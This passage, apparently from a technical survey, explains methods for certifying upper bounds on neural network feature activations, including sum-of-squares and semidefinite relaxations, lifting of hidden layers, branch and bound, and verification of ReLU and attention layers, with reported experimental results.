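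| 512 | 2 | 4 | 131,841 | 139 GB |
| 784 | 2 | 4 | 308,505 | 761 GB |
| 512 | 4 | 8 | 2.9 billion | 68 exabytes |

The 512 inputs match the state size of the small story-writing model that Pearce and colleagues studied, and 784 is the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. A solver needs several matrices of this size and must factor them repeatedly. Each factorization takes time that grows with the cube of the number of rows. The solver also has to match every coefficient of a polynomial of degree $2k$, which adds 2.9 billion equations at order 2 with 512 inputs.

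So order 2 is already impractical for one layer of a small language model, and bounding a feature after three bilinear layers requires at least order 4.

### Treating hidden layers as variables

The degree grows only because the feature is written as a function of the input alone. Consider a feature after three bilinear layers:

$$h = (W_1x)\odot(V_1x), \qquad h' = (W_2h)\odot(V_2h), \qquad f = h'^TQh'.$$

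The feature's activation is a polynomial of degree 8 in $x$. If the auditor treats $h$ and $h'$ as additional variables, every equation is quadratic, and order 1 is enough to write down a relaxation. With 512 numbers per layer, the relaxation's matrix has 1,537 rows, compared with 2.9 billion when $x$ is the only variable.

This step, called *lifting*, also works for other components. A bilinear attention layer becomes three sets of quadratic equations, one for the scores, one for their products and one for the weighting of the values. RMSNorm is not a polynomial because it divides by a length, but it can also be lifted. Its output $s$ before the gain satisfies $\rho s = h$ and $\rho^2 = \|h\|^2/d + \epsilon$, where $\rho > 0$ is a new variable and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero.

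The lifted problem has the same maximum as the original, but its order-1 relaxation can be useless without further constraints. Take $f = x^4$ on $[-1,1]$, with $h = x^2$ and therefore $f = h^2$. The relaxation replaces $h^2$ with an independent unknown $H$ and requires only $H \ge h^2$, so $H$ can be arbitrarily large and there is no finite bound. The remedy is to state something that is already true, namely that $h$ lies between 0 and 1. The constraint $h(1-h) \ge 0$ then gives $H \le h \le 1$, and the certificate is

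$$1 - h^2 = h(1-h) + (1 - x^2) + (x^2 - h),$$

whose last term is zero by the definition of $h$.

A lifted proof therefore needs a range for every hidden unit. If the first layer's inputs lie on a sphere, the closed formula for one product gives the exact range of each of its units. Later layers need estimates, and the errors compound because each layer squares its input. If the estimate at each layer added a further factor of 1.5 and the proof passed only these ranges forward, the bound after three layers would be about 17 times too high. Solving for all the layers together avoids some of this error, and RMSNorm limits it by returning the state to a sphere before each layer.

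### Exploiting the chain

In a stack of layers, each hidden state depends directly only on the one before. Balada Gaggioli and colleagues exploit this pattern for polynomials of the form

$$s_1 = F_1(x_1), \qquad s_i = F_i(s_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad f = s_n,$$

where each $s_i$ is a short list of numbers, the state, and each step reads one new input $x_i$. They call the length $r$ of the state the rank. Written out in full, $f$ may contain every possible monomial, but each equation involves only a few variables.

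Their first method, the chordal hierarchy, replaces the single large matrix with one small matrix per step, which covers $s_{i-1}$, $x_i$ and $s_i$. Neighbouring matrices must agree on the state they share. Each matrix covers $2r+1$ variables, so its size depends on the rank and the order but not on the number of steps.

The second method, the push-forward hierarchy, uses only $r+1$ variables per matrix. For an upper bound, it looks for a polynomial $V_i$ at each step that limits the final output given the current state:

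$$f \le V_{n-1}(s_{n-1}) \le \dots \le V_1(s_1) \le t.$$

A separate SOS certificate proves each inequality, and the inequalities together imply $f \le t$. Substituting $F_i$ into $V_i$ raises the degree, so this method suits large states with low-degree steps, whereas the chordal method suits small states with high-degree steps.

The chordal and push-forward methods both converge to the true optimum as the order rises. In a test on random compositions whose states were pairs of numbers, the standard hierarchy took 2.3 seconds with four variables and exceeded a five-minute limit with five. With six variables, the chordal method took 4.7 seconds and the push-forward method took 1.3 seconds, though the push-forward bound was visibly looser.

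Balada Gaggioli and colleagues applied the chordal method to a neural network that runs for 20 steps, with a state of three numbers and one input between −1 and 1 at each step. Each step applies a random linear map to the state and input, then applies the function $u + \alpha u^3$ to each entry of the result. The final state has degree $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion, in the inputs, so the monomials are too numerous to list in any standard hierarchy. The researchers computed upper and lower bounds on one entry of the state at each step and judged them tight. All 50 random trajectories stayed between these bounds.

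This is their closest example to an activation bound for a deep polynomial network, but it was an easy case. The entries of the matrices that carry the state forward had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the influence of early inputs fades within a few steps. The network is also more like a recurrent network that reads one number at a time than an image classifier, whose first layer reads hundreds of pixels at once.

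The dual solution can also provide a candidate for the worst input. For a two-state Markov chain with adjustable transition probabilities, Balada Gaggioli and colleagues took candidate settings from the computed averages. These settings gave values close to the upper bound, while gradient descent stopped well below it.

### A computed bound that was wrong

To test much larger problems, they built polynomials with a known minimum. Each comes from a product of $n$ two-by-two matrices that differ slightly from the identity, and every difference is non-negative and vanishes at $x_i = -1$. The minimum is exactly 2, so a valid lower bound from the hierarchy cannot be greater than 2.

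| Variables | Chordal bound | Chordal time | Push-forward bound | Push-forward time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.000001 | 6.5 s | 2.000000 | 0.9 s |
| 100 | 2.001614 | 148 s | 2.000006 | 2.3 s |
| 200 | 2.048100 | 197 s | 2.000290 | 10 s |
| 1,000 | 2.075775 | 36 min | 2.045234 | 30 s |

Solving problems with 1,000 variables on a laptop is impressive, but both answers in the last row are false as bounds, because setting every $x_i$ to −1 gives the value 2, which is lower than both. Balada Gaggioli and colleagues acknowledge computational errors of about 4% and 2%, but they knew the correct answer in advance. An auditor who negated the polynomial and asked for its maximum would have concluded that the feature never exceeds −2.045, when it actually reaches −2. The theory assumes exact arithmetic, so it would not have revealed the error.

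The error arises because a semidefinite solver rounds numbers and stops when its equations hold to within a tolerance. The two sides of the certificate then differ by a small polynomial, and a Gram matrix may have a slightly negative eigenvalue, so the solver's output is strictly only a candidate proof.

On the box $[-1,1]^n$, we can correct for a mismatch between the two sides by raising $t$ by the sum of the absolute values of the leftover coefficients, because no monomial exceeds 1 in absolute value. A slightly negative eigenvalue requires the same correction as in the Shor relaxation, which is its absolute value times the number of rows. These corrections are negligible for small problems, but for 512 inputs at order 2, an error of $10^{-8}$ in each of 2.9 billion coefficients could add 29 to the bound.

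### Turning solver output into a proof

The alternative is to convert the solution into fractions and check it exactly. *IneqAgent* (2026) describes the usual steps. After solving numerically, the program rounds the entries of the Gram matrix to nearby fractions, then adjusts them until the polynomial identity holds exactly. It then rechecks that no eigenvalue is negative by factoring the matrix as $LDL^T$ in exact arithmetic, where $L$ is triangular and $D$ is diagonal. If no entry of $D$ is negative, the factorisation gives the squares and their weights.

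Rounding is most likely to fail when the bound is tight. If $f$ reaches $t$ at some input $x^*$, every term of the certificate must vanish there, so $z(x^*)^TG\,z(x^*) = 0$ and $G$ has a zero eigenvalue. The slightest rounding can make that eigenvalue negative. An auditor can avoid this by proving a slightly higher bound $t$, which usually allows all the eigenvalues to be positive. *Dual certificates and efficient rational sum-of-squares decompositions for polynomial optimization* (2021) shows that if the polynomial lies far enough inside the set of sums of squares, a sufficiently accurate numerical solution of the dual problem determines an exact certificate.

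*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), which searches for controllers that come with stability proofs, reports that its exact check takes milliseconds. The proof checker Lean can confirm the result independently. In *A Proof of the Dittert Conjecture in Dimension 4* (2026), for example, Lean checked a certificate with one main block and 136 small ones, verifying that all the weights were non-negative and that the two sides of the identity were the same polynomial.

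These examples involve few variables. Polak's exact certificate has eight, and even that required exploiting symmetry and discarding most of the monomials before rounding. It disproved a conjecture about the best constant for $x_1x_2\cdots x_8$ on the unit box by proving a lower bound of −0.011, above the conjectured −0.0125. A solver's numerical output had already suggested the better constant, but disproving the conjecture required the exact check. Exact rounding for a lifted network with thousands of variables would need the same care on a much larger scale.

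### From rank 2 to the width of a real layer

The state in the 1,000-variable test had two numbers, whereas a layer of the story-writing model has 512. The chain structure keeps the matrices from growing with depth, but they still grow with width. With 512 numbers per state, each chordal matrix at order 2 would cover 1,025 variables and have 526,851 rows, taking up 2.2 terabytes in double precision. The push-forward matrices would have 132,355 rows each, slightly more than the standard hierarchy needs for a single layer.

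Even small increases in rank require much more computation. With a state of four numbers, the chordal method handled two variables in 4.8 seconds but did not finish three within five minutes. The push-forward method solved six variables in seven seconds, but at five variables its lower bound was looser than the standard hierarchy's (−4.54 against −3.86).

Order 1 remains feasible at full width, and it can be strengthened selectively. Chen and colleagues kept one order-1 matrix for all the variables and added small order-2 matrices for groups of closely related ones, in pairs. They used this to bound how fast one output of a trained digit classifier, with 784 inputs and 500 ordinary hidden units, can change. Order 1 alone, known as the Shor relaxation, gave an upper bound of 17.85 in 48 minutes, and the strengthened version gave 14.56 in about three and a half hours. Random sampling found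 9.69, so the strengthened bound is at most about 1.5 times the true value. The network is as wide as a small real layer, but it has only one hidden layer.

A theorem that order 2 is exact would help more, but the known conditions exclude most trained layers. Azuma and colleagues proved such a theorem for networks with a single layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. It requires that each unit share inputs with at most one other, except for units that never switch between zero and positive over the domain, whereas in an ordinary trained layer every unit receives every input.

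Low-rank features are more promising, even with hundreds of inputs. If $Q$ has only $r$ nonzero eigenvalues, the feature depends on the input only through the $r$ numbers $v_i^Tx$, where the $v_i$ are the corresponding eigenvectors. One can compute these numbers by reading the inputs one at a time and keeping $r$ running sums. These sums form a state of length $r$, and the feature becomes a chain with one step per input. For a single product, $r$ is 2 regardless of the number of pixels.

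Pearce and colleagues found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit preserved nearly all of a classifier's accuracy. A ten-eigenvector feature of 784 pixels would need push-forward matrices of only 78 rows at order 2, but about 784,000 linear equations would connect them, roughly 110 times as many as in the 1,000-variable test. Balada Gaggioli and colleagues did not try features like this, so the running time and the gain over the Shor bound are unknown. A proof for the full feature would also have to bound the eigenvalues left out.

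Stacked layers are harder to compress. A *tensor train* represents a polynomial using a small state that each step updates linearly, but bilinear layers square the state. Balada Gaggioli and colleagues show with the recursion $s_i = s_{i-1}^2 + x_i$ that a chain with a one-number state may have no tensor train of bounded size, because linear steps would have to carry $s_i^2$, $s_i^4$, $s_i^8$ and so on. The size of a tensor train also depends on the order of the inputs. One of their six-variable polynomials has rank 2 in its natural order, but reading the odd-numbered variables before the even-numbered ones raises the rank to 18.

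### Smaller bases and certificates in training

Leaving monomials out of $z(x)$ also shrinks the problem. Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, trained a transformer to predict which monomials a proof needs. A wrong prediction cannot produce a false proof, because the semidefinite program must still find a valid Gram matrix. If it finds none, the algorithm adds monomials and tries again, until it has tried every candidate.

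For sparse polynomials with 6 variables and degree 20, the predicted lists averaged 73 monomials, compared with 233 for a standard geometric rule and 26,334 for the full list. The average time fell from 1,606 seconds to 7. The method also took 18 seconds to solve problems with 100 variables and degree 10, on which three other solvers ran out of memory or time.

Pelleriti and colleagues built all their test polynomials from short lists of monomials, so they knew that short proofs existed. Before any repair, the transformer succeeded on 85–95% of sparse and block-structured cases but failed on up to 100% of complex dense ones. Features after two fully connected layers are dense, and predicting the monomials could not help much with them. With 512 inputs, a typical one contains 2.8 billion products of four different inputs. On a box at order 2, these products can come only from $\sigma_0$, because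 every degree-4 term of $\sigma_i(1 - x_i^2)$ contains a square. Each must be a product of two monomials on the list, so the list needs at least 75,000 of the 131,841 monomials.

Developers could instead train a network so that its features have low certified bounds. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reduces the time and memory needed for this kind of training. Its method solves a sparse SOS program inside the training loop and computes how the certified value changes with the polynomial's coefficients. The derivative with respect to each coefficient is the average the solver has already computed for the corresponding monomial. On a chain-like problem with 128 variables, each training call was 2.65 times as fast as with a general-purpose method using the same sparse program. With 384 variables, the sparse method used 1.69 GiB of memory, compared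 with 164 GiB for a dense version.

They also trained a model to propose designs whose certified lower bound had to exceed a set margin. All 160 designs it produced met this requirement. When they trained on sampled points instead, 30 of 160 designs missed it, all from two of the five training runs.

The method relies on small groups of interacting variables. In tests, splitting the matrix began to save time at 96 variables for groups of four, but only at 224 variables for groups of eight. The method also keeps the constraints fixed and lets training change only the objective. This is enough for one bilinear layer, since the weights appear only in $Q$. In a lifted stack, the weights of the earlier layers appear in the constraints, so the current version could adjust only the last layer. Gursoy and Mansard describe their certificates as valid up to solver tolerance, so a developer who trained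 a network this way would still have to check the final bound exactly.

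## Faster bounds and splitting the input domain

Semidefinite and sum-of-squares bounds take a lot of computation once there are a few hundred inputs. Faster methods usually give looser bounds, but an auditor can tighten them by splitting the input domain into pieces and bounding the feature on each piece. Most of this work comes from network verification, where the usual task is to prove that no small change to an image alters the class a classifier assigns to it.

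### Intervals and linear bounds

Interval arithmetic carries a range for every number through the network. A weighted sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at the top of their ranges and those with negative weights are at the bottom. If $a$ lies in $[l, u]$ and $b$ lies in $[l', u']$, the extremes of $ab$ are among the four products $ll'$, $lu'$, $ul'$ and $uu'$. The whole calculation takes little more compute than running the network.

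The ranges don't record which quantities depend on the same input. For example, suppose two hidden units both compute $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)$ and the feature subtracts one from the other. The feature is always zero, but with inputs between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, each unit ranges from $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)^2$, so the interval bound on the feature is $4\varepsilon$.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of the dependence by replacing each product with linear functions above and below it. Since $(a - l)(u' - b)$ is never negative,

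$$ab \le u'a + lb - lu',$$

and a similar argument gives a linear lower bound. Contributions from different hidden units can then cancel before the verifier takes the maximum over the box. In the example, the bound falls from $4\varepsilon$ to $4\varepsilon^2$, or from 0.04 to 0.0004 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

### Convexification

Convexification treats the whole function at once. It bounds a smooth function $g$ from below, so for an upper bound on a feature $f$ one applies it to $g = -f$ and flips the sign of the result. On a box with $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$, define

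$$g_\alpha(x) = g(x) + \alpha \sum_i (x_i - l_i)(x_i - u_i).$$

No term of the sum is positive inside the box, so $g_\alpha$ is never larger than $g$. The sum also adds $2\alpha$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If $\alpha$ is large enough, no eigenvalue is negative anywhere in the box and $g_\alpha$ is convex. Step-by-step descent then converges to its global minimum, which is a lower bound on $g$. The bound is too low by at most

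$$\frac{\alpha}{4} \sum_i (u_i - l_i)^2.$$

For a pure quadratic feature on $[-1,1]^n$, the smallest valid $\alpha$ is the top eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ of $Q$, if it is positive. This gives a bound of $n\lambda_1$, the same as the Shor dual with equal weights. Optimizing a separate $\alpha_i$ for each input gives the full Shor bound.

At higher degrees the Hessian changes from point to point. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) uses interval arithmetic to bound each of its entries over the box. The paper uses these ranges to build one matrix whose lowest eigenvalue is at most that of every possible Hessian, then estimates the matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value by repeated multiplication. It computes these products from the weights without storing the matrix. Two numerical steps err in the unsafe direction, because the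 eigenvalue estimate approaches the true value from below and a descent stopped early returns a value above the minimum. A strict certificate would need a margin for each.

### Branch and bound

If the bound on a box is too loose, a verifier can cut the box in two and bound each half. *Branch and bound* repeats this process and, when looking for a maximum, can drop any piece whose upper bound is below the highest activation found so far. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the equivalent rule for a minimum and notes that the scheme isn't specific to any type of network. An auditor who only wants to show that a feature stays below a threshold can also drop each piece as soon as its upper bound is below that threshold.

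The triangle feature $-(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$ has a maximum of 1 on $[-1,1]^3$ and a Shor bound of 1.5. Its top eigenvalue is ½, so convexification also gives a bound of 1.5. Suppose the auditor wants to prove that the feature stays below 1.2.

Splitting the range of $x_1$ at zero doesn't help, because the bound on each half is still 1.5. After a split on $x_2$ as well, the bound is 1.125 on the two pieces where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, but still 1.5 on the two where the signs differ. Splitting those two on $x_3$ lowers their bounds to 1.125. The bounds on the resulting six boxes prove that the feature never exceeds 1.125, which answers the question.

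Halving every side of the box cut the gap from 0.5 to 0.125, the fourfold reduction suggested by the error formula, which depends on the squares of the side lengths. Halving every side takes at most eight boxes in three dimensions and up to $2^n$ in $n$ dimensions.

### The first verifier for polynomial networks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined convexification with branch and bound in the first verifier for polynomial networks. In their main network design, each layer multiplies the hidden state element by element with a new linear function of the original input, which raises the polynomial's degree by one. A network of degree 2 is a bilinear layer with a bias, followed by a linear output.

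To verify an image, they minimise the correct class's output minus each other class's output, over all images whose pixels differ from the original by at most $\varepsilon$. They always split the widest pixel range in half. *Verified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the class. An attack gives an upper limit on verified accuracy, because an image can't be verified if the attack has found a permitted change that alters its class.

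The table shows Abad Rocamora and colleagues' results for three ways of computing bounds on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. A *zonotope* is a set of possible values described with shared variables, which show which quantities rise and fall together.

| Degree | Largest pixel change | Intervals | Zonotopes | Convexification | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/255 | 0% | 23.3% | 44.4% | 44.6% |
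| 2 | 2/255 | 0% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 1/255 | 0% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 2/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% |

Convexification came close to the ceiling in three of the four cases, but it averaged between 89 and 275 seconds per image, compared with at most 2.2 seconds for zonotopes. Intervals failed on every image, including those in tests on two other datasets.

They also compared their verifier with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that can solve non-convex quadratic problems exactly. On degree-2 networks with 16 hidden units and CIFAR10 images, the two methods gave the same result for all 460 correctly classified images at 1/255. Their verifier averaged 1.0 second, while Gurobi averaged 250 seconds. On images of 96 by 96 pixels, Gurobi ran out of memory because it needs the full matrix $Q$, which has 764 million entries at that size. Their verifier took 3.6 seconds because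 it works directly with the factors of $Q$.

Gurobi was better at finishing hard cases. With pixel changes of up to 0.06 on handwritten digits, the new verifier left 16 of 961 images undecided after its 60-second limit, while Gurobi, which had no time limit, decided all of them in an average of 4.5 seconds.

The method works poorly on high-degree networks. A degree-5 network for handwritten digits reached 88.0% verified accuracy against an upper bound of 91.1%, but a degree-8 network reached only 0.6% against 91.6%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute this to the interval step, whose errors accumulate from layer to layer. Width also matters, since a narrower degree-5 network, tested at a different benchmark setting, reached only 24.7% against 81.1%.

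### Later work on networks with products

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, split the ranges of hidden units instead of pixels. Their verifier, GenBaB, uses linear bound propagation and handles products, divisions, sines and exponentials. Before each split, it estimates which unit to split to tighten the bound most and looks up a good split point in a precomputed table.

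The GenBaB experiments included small vision transformers, whose attention layers multiply internal quantities together, on CIFAR10 images with perturbations of up to 1/255 per pixel. The test set excluded images that basic linear bounds could already verify or on which an attack succeeded. For a model with one layer and six attention heads, this left 92 images. Linear bounds with optimised slopes verified 3 of them, and GenBaB verified 72.

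Most of this gain came from splitting the models' ReLU units, so it is not strong evidence for splitting products. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 70 images, and splitting the other operations as well added two. A benchmark on planning electricity generation gives better evidence for polynomial features, because the properties to be proved contain products and squares. GenBaB proved all 22 cases that had no known counterexample, compared with 16 without splitting.

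*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) instead computes the exact distance from an input to the nearest point where the classification changes. At that point, the derivatives satisfy a system of polynomial equations. The algorithm follows every complex solution from a simpler system to this one and keeps the nearest real solution. The amount of computation depends on the number of complex solutions.

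For one layer of squared units, this number is at most twice the number of inputs, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. With two such layers, each at least as wide as the input, the formula gives

$$4\,(1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{783}) \approx 10^{374}.$$

Since $ab = \tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2$, a bilinear layer is a layer of squared units with paired weights. These numbers are therefore also upper limits for bilinear layers. On a ball, a trust-region calculation gives the exact maximum of a quadratic but not of a polynomial of degree 4, which is consistent with the jump from one layer to two. Narrow hidden layers reduce the count, though Alexandr and colleagues' computed examples for deep networks have at most five inputs.

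### Semidefinite bounds without the full matrix

General-purpose semidefinite solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of activations. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would require about 10 petabytes. Their solver needs memory proportional to the number of activations.

It works entirely in the dual. For a quadratic feature on $[-1,1]^n$, any non-negative weights $d_i$ give the valid bound

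$$U(d) = \sum_i d_i + n \max\big(0,\ \lambda_{\max}(Q - D)\big),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $D$ is again the diagonal matrix of weights. The second term is the same correction that repairs rounding errors in a Shor certificate. The solver adjusts the weights step by step to lower this kind of bound and can stop at any time. The Lanczos method supplies the eigenvalue at each step, and for a neural network its matrix multiplications amount to forward and backward passes. On a large convolutional network, a step took 0.2 seconds. The final bound requires an exact eigenvalue computation, which took five minutes.

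The largest network they tested had about 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. On CIFAR10 at 2/255, they verified 32.8% of images, compared with 2.2% using linear programming and a ceiling of 64.0%. Each image took up to three hours. On a network with a tenth as many parameters, they verified 39.6%, closer to its ceiling of 53.0%. In preliminary tests on larger networks, the gap widened further.

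One of their experiments is closer to bounding a feature. They took a network that generates digit images from a short internal code and bounded the squared distance between its output and a target image, which is a quadratic function of the output. For small changes to the code, the upper bound closely matched what an attack could achieve. The method could verify changes to the code about 50 times as large as those interval arithmetic could verify.

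*Low-rank methods* save memory by writing the relaxation's matrix as $X = RR^T$, where $R$ has only a few columns. The factored problem is no longer convex, so proving a bound still requires a dual certificate. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a low-rank solver on nine networks. On the smallest, a fully connected digit classifier, the solver verified 53% of images, where at most 54% could be verified, and took about 18 minutes per image. It was too slow for the other eight networks.

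SDP-CROWN adds semidefinite reasoning to linear bound propagation. When the permitted changes form a ball, ordinary propagation encloses it in a box whose corners lie $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope of each linear bound but uses the ball directly to compute a tighter constant term. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation needs $n^2$. For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, the constant term improves by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

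The largest network that Chiu and colleagues tested had 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of images, against a ceiling of 72.5%, and took 73 seconds per image. Ordinary linear propagation verified 2.5%, and multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer verified 47.5%. Chiu and colleagues had trained all nine networks to keep this product small, which makes verification easier. SDP-CROWN also trades some tightness for speed, and on the small digit classifier it verified 32.5% of images, compared with 53% for the low-rank solver.

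Its formula applies to ReLU layers, but the trust-region calculation provides a counterpart for bilinear layers. For any slope $b$, this calculation gives the smallest constant $t$ such that $x^TQx \le b^Tx + t$ everywhere in a ball, and it also has a single parameter, $\mu$. A verifier could therefore pass linear bounds backwards through a stack of bilinear layers if each layer's input lies in a known ball, as it does after RMSNorm.

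### From one data point to the whole domain

Nearly all of these tests cover a small neighbourhood of one data point. A box that allows each of a CIFAR10 image's 3,072 pixel values to change by up to 2/255 fills at most $10^{-5543}$ of the full pixel box. The verified accuracies are therefore little evidence of how tight the same methods would be for a feature over its whole input domain.

Small neighbourhoods are easier because a smooth function is almost linear near any point. When every pixel can move by $\varepsilon$, the linear part of the function varies in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the convexification error is at most $\alpha n\varepsilon^2$. Shrinking the neighbourhood therefore makes the error small compared with the linear variation. Enlarging $\varepsilon$ from 2/255 to the half-width of the whole pixel box multiplies the error bound by about 4,000 for a quadratic. For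 polynomials of higher degree, $\alpha$ also grows, because the Hessian varies more over a larger box.

On CIFAR10, doubling the permitted change from 1/255 to 2/255 widened the gap between verified accuracy and the ceiling from 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points at degree 2, and from 1.2 to 14 points at degree 4.

Chiu and colleagues note that every convex relaxation must become loose for large enough perturbations, since the exact problem is NP-hard. They point out that this matters less for robustness, because once an attack has found a misclassified image there is nothing left to prove. For feature bounds, looseness remains a problem however large the domain is, because the feature's maximum activation over the whole domain is still meaningful.

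### Splitting in hundreds of dimensions

Branch and bound converges to the exact maximum in theory, but it makes little progress with hundreds of inputs. For a feature of 784 pixels, halving every side of the input box would reduce the error limit to a quarter, but it would create $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$. With a more realistic million boxes, an even division allows 20 successive cuts. Each box then has 20 of its 784 sides halved, which lowers the error limit by 1.9%. A trillion boxes would lower it by 3.8%.

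Discarding boxes early helps, and some pixels matter more than others, so the real improvement could be larger. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues' results suggest that input size is a serious obstacle. They trained degree-4 networks on the same photographs at three resolutions and verified them at 1/255. Verified accuracy was 17.9% against a ceiling of 18.0% at 32 by 32 pixels, and 4.8% against a ceiling of 10.6% at 96 by 96. The networks differed too, so not all of this difference comes from the verifier.

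Low-rank quadratic features are much easier to split if the auditor cuts along eigenvectors instead of pixels. Write the feature as $\sum_i \lambda_i p_i^2$, where $p_i = v_i^Tx$. The terms with negative eigenvalues are already concave and don't need splitting. For a positive eigenvalue, restrict $p_i$ to a range $[l, u]$. On that range

$$p_i^2 \le (l + u)\,p_i - lu,$$

with an error of at most $(u-l)^2/4$. Substituting these linear bounds makes the whole function concave, so finding its maximum on each piece is a convex problem.

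The number of pieces then depends on how many eigenvalues are positive. A single product has at most one positive eigenvalue, whatever the number of pixels, and dividing its range into ten pieces brings the error below 1% of $n\lambda_1$. A feature with five positive eigenvalues would need 100,000 pieces at the same resolution, which is feasible. If $Q$ has many small eigenvalues, the auditor can omit them and add $n$ times the largest omitted positive eigenvalue to the bound.

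For a full-rank feature with 392 positive eigenvalues out of 784, splitting each positive direction into just two pieces gives about $10^{118}$ combinations. Stacked layers have a similar problem, because a proof must bound every hidden product from above and below. With 512 hidden units in an earlier layer, halving the range of one factor in each product gives about $10^{154}$ combinations before any pruning.

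## Ordinary activation functions, attention and imperfect feature dictionaries

Most deployed models are not polynomial, because their MLPs use activation functions such as ReLU and their attention layers use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An auditor can still apply semidefinite methods by replacing each of these functions with quadratic conditions that its input and output always satisfy.

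### ReLU as a set of quadratic constraints

For a hidden unit with input $a$ and output $z$, the equation $z = \max(a, 0)$ is equivalent to

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z(z - a) = 0.$$

The equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $a$, and the inequalities select the larger. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) turns this description into an SDP by applying the Shor relaxation to the inputs and hidden units together.

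One of their examples has two hidden units, $z_1 = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0)$ and $z_2 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$. On the box $[-1,1]^2$, the feature $z_1 + z_2$ has a maximum of 2. Linear programming bounds each unit separately by a straight line above its graph, which gives a bound of 3 for the feature. The SDP also accounts for the units' dependence on the same two inputs, which lowers the bound to $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$.

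Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for a feature that sums $m$ units with random weights of ±1 on $d$ inputs, the linear-programming bound over the whole box $[-1,1]^d$ is at least $md/2$. With high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. A random corner of the box produces an activation of about $0.4\,m\sqrt d$. So when there are at least as many units as inputs, the SDP bound is within a constant factor of the true maximum, while linear programming overestimates it by a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$. This result covers a whole domain, unlike most results in network verification, but it applies only to random weights.

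On a digit classifier with three hidden layers and pixel changes of up to 0.1, the SDP failed to certify 18% of images, while an attack could change the classification of 9%. Linear programming certified none. The SDP failed on more than 90% of images without ranges for the hidden units' values. Lifted proofs for polynomial layers also need these ranges. Each image took about 25 minutes, although the fast SDP solvers described earlier shorten such computations.

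### Other activation functions and attention

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, cover other activation functions through their slopes. If the slope of $\varphi$ always lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then for any two inputs $a$ and $b$

$$\big(\varphi(a) - \varphi(b) - \alpha(a-b)\big)\big(\varphi(a) - \varphi(b) - \beta(a-b)\big) \le 0.$$

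This condition is quadratic in the inputs and outputs. For ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ are valid, and softmax satisfies a vector version of the condition. The smooth gate in SwiGLU layers has slopes between about −0.1 and 1.1. To prove a bound, the auditor combines these conditions with non-negative weights, as in the S-lemma, but the bound is no longer always exact when there are many constraints.

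Slope conditions describe a function only loosely. The identity function also satisfies the condition for slopes between 0 and 1, so a proof that uses only this condition must also hold for a network with no activation functions. Fazlyab and colleagues tighten the description by applying the inequality to pairs of units, even in different layers, which they can do because all units share one function. They also use known input ranges. For example, if the input $a$ of a tanh unit lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between $0.76a$ and $a$.

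In attention, the products of scores and values become quadratic equations through lifting, as for bilinear attention. Softmax also has an advantage over bilinear attention. Its weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so a head's output is a weighted average of one vector per position. If that vector is $Ux_j$ and each $x_j$ lies on the RMSNorm sphere, then a linear feature with direction $u$ never exceeds

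$$\sqrt d\,\|U^Tu\|$$

for a text of any length. The bound ignores the scores altogether, and it is exact if every position can take any state on the sphere, because all positions can then hold the worst one. It applies only to a feature read directly from one head's output.

### When the ReLU relaxation is exact

The relaxation is exact when the vectors it substitutes for numbers all lie along one axis. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) works out when this happens for one attack problem. The problem is to find the smallest change to a given image that brings the last hidden layer's activations within a distance $\rho$ of a given list of targets.

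For one hidden layer, the relaxation is exact if $\rho$ is small compared with the target activations and the image starts reasonably close to the target. The proof inverts $WW^T$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, so the layer can't have more units than inputs.

With several layers the relaxation is usually loose, even when the extra layer leaves the function unchanged, as when ReLU is applied twice. Moving a hidden unit's vector off the axis lowers one part of the relaxed objective but makes the vector longer. With one layer, the vector must stay inside a ball, where the added length outweighs the benefit of the move. A second layer replaces the ball with a region bounded by a hyperbola, along which the vector hardly lengthens, so an off-axis solution can be better than one on the axis. In tests on a convolutional digit classifier, Zhang found the relaxation exact in 100% of cases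 for one layer and in none for two or more, apart from numerical trouble at extreme values of $\rho$.

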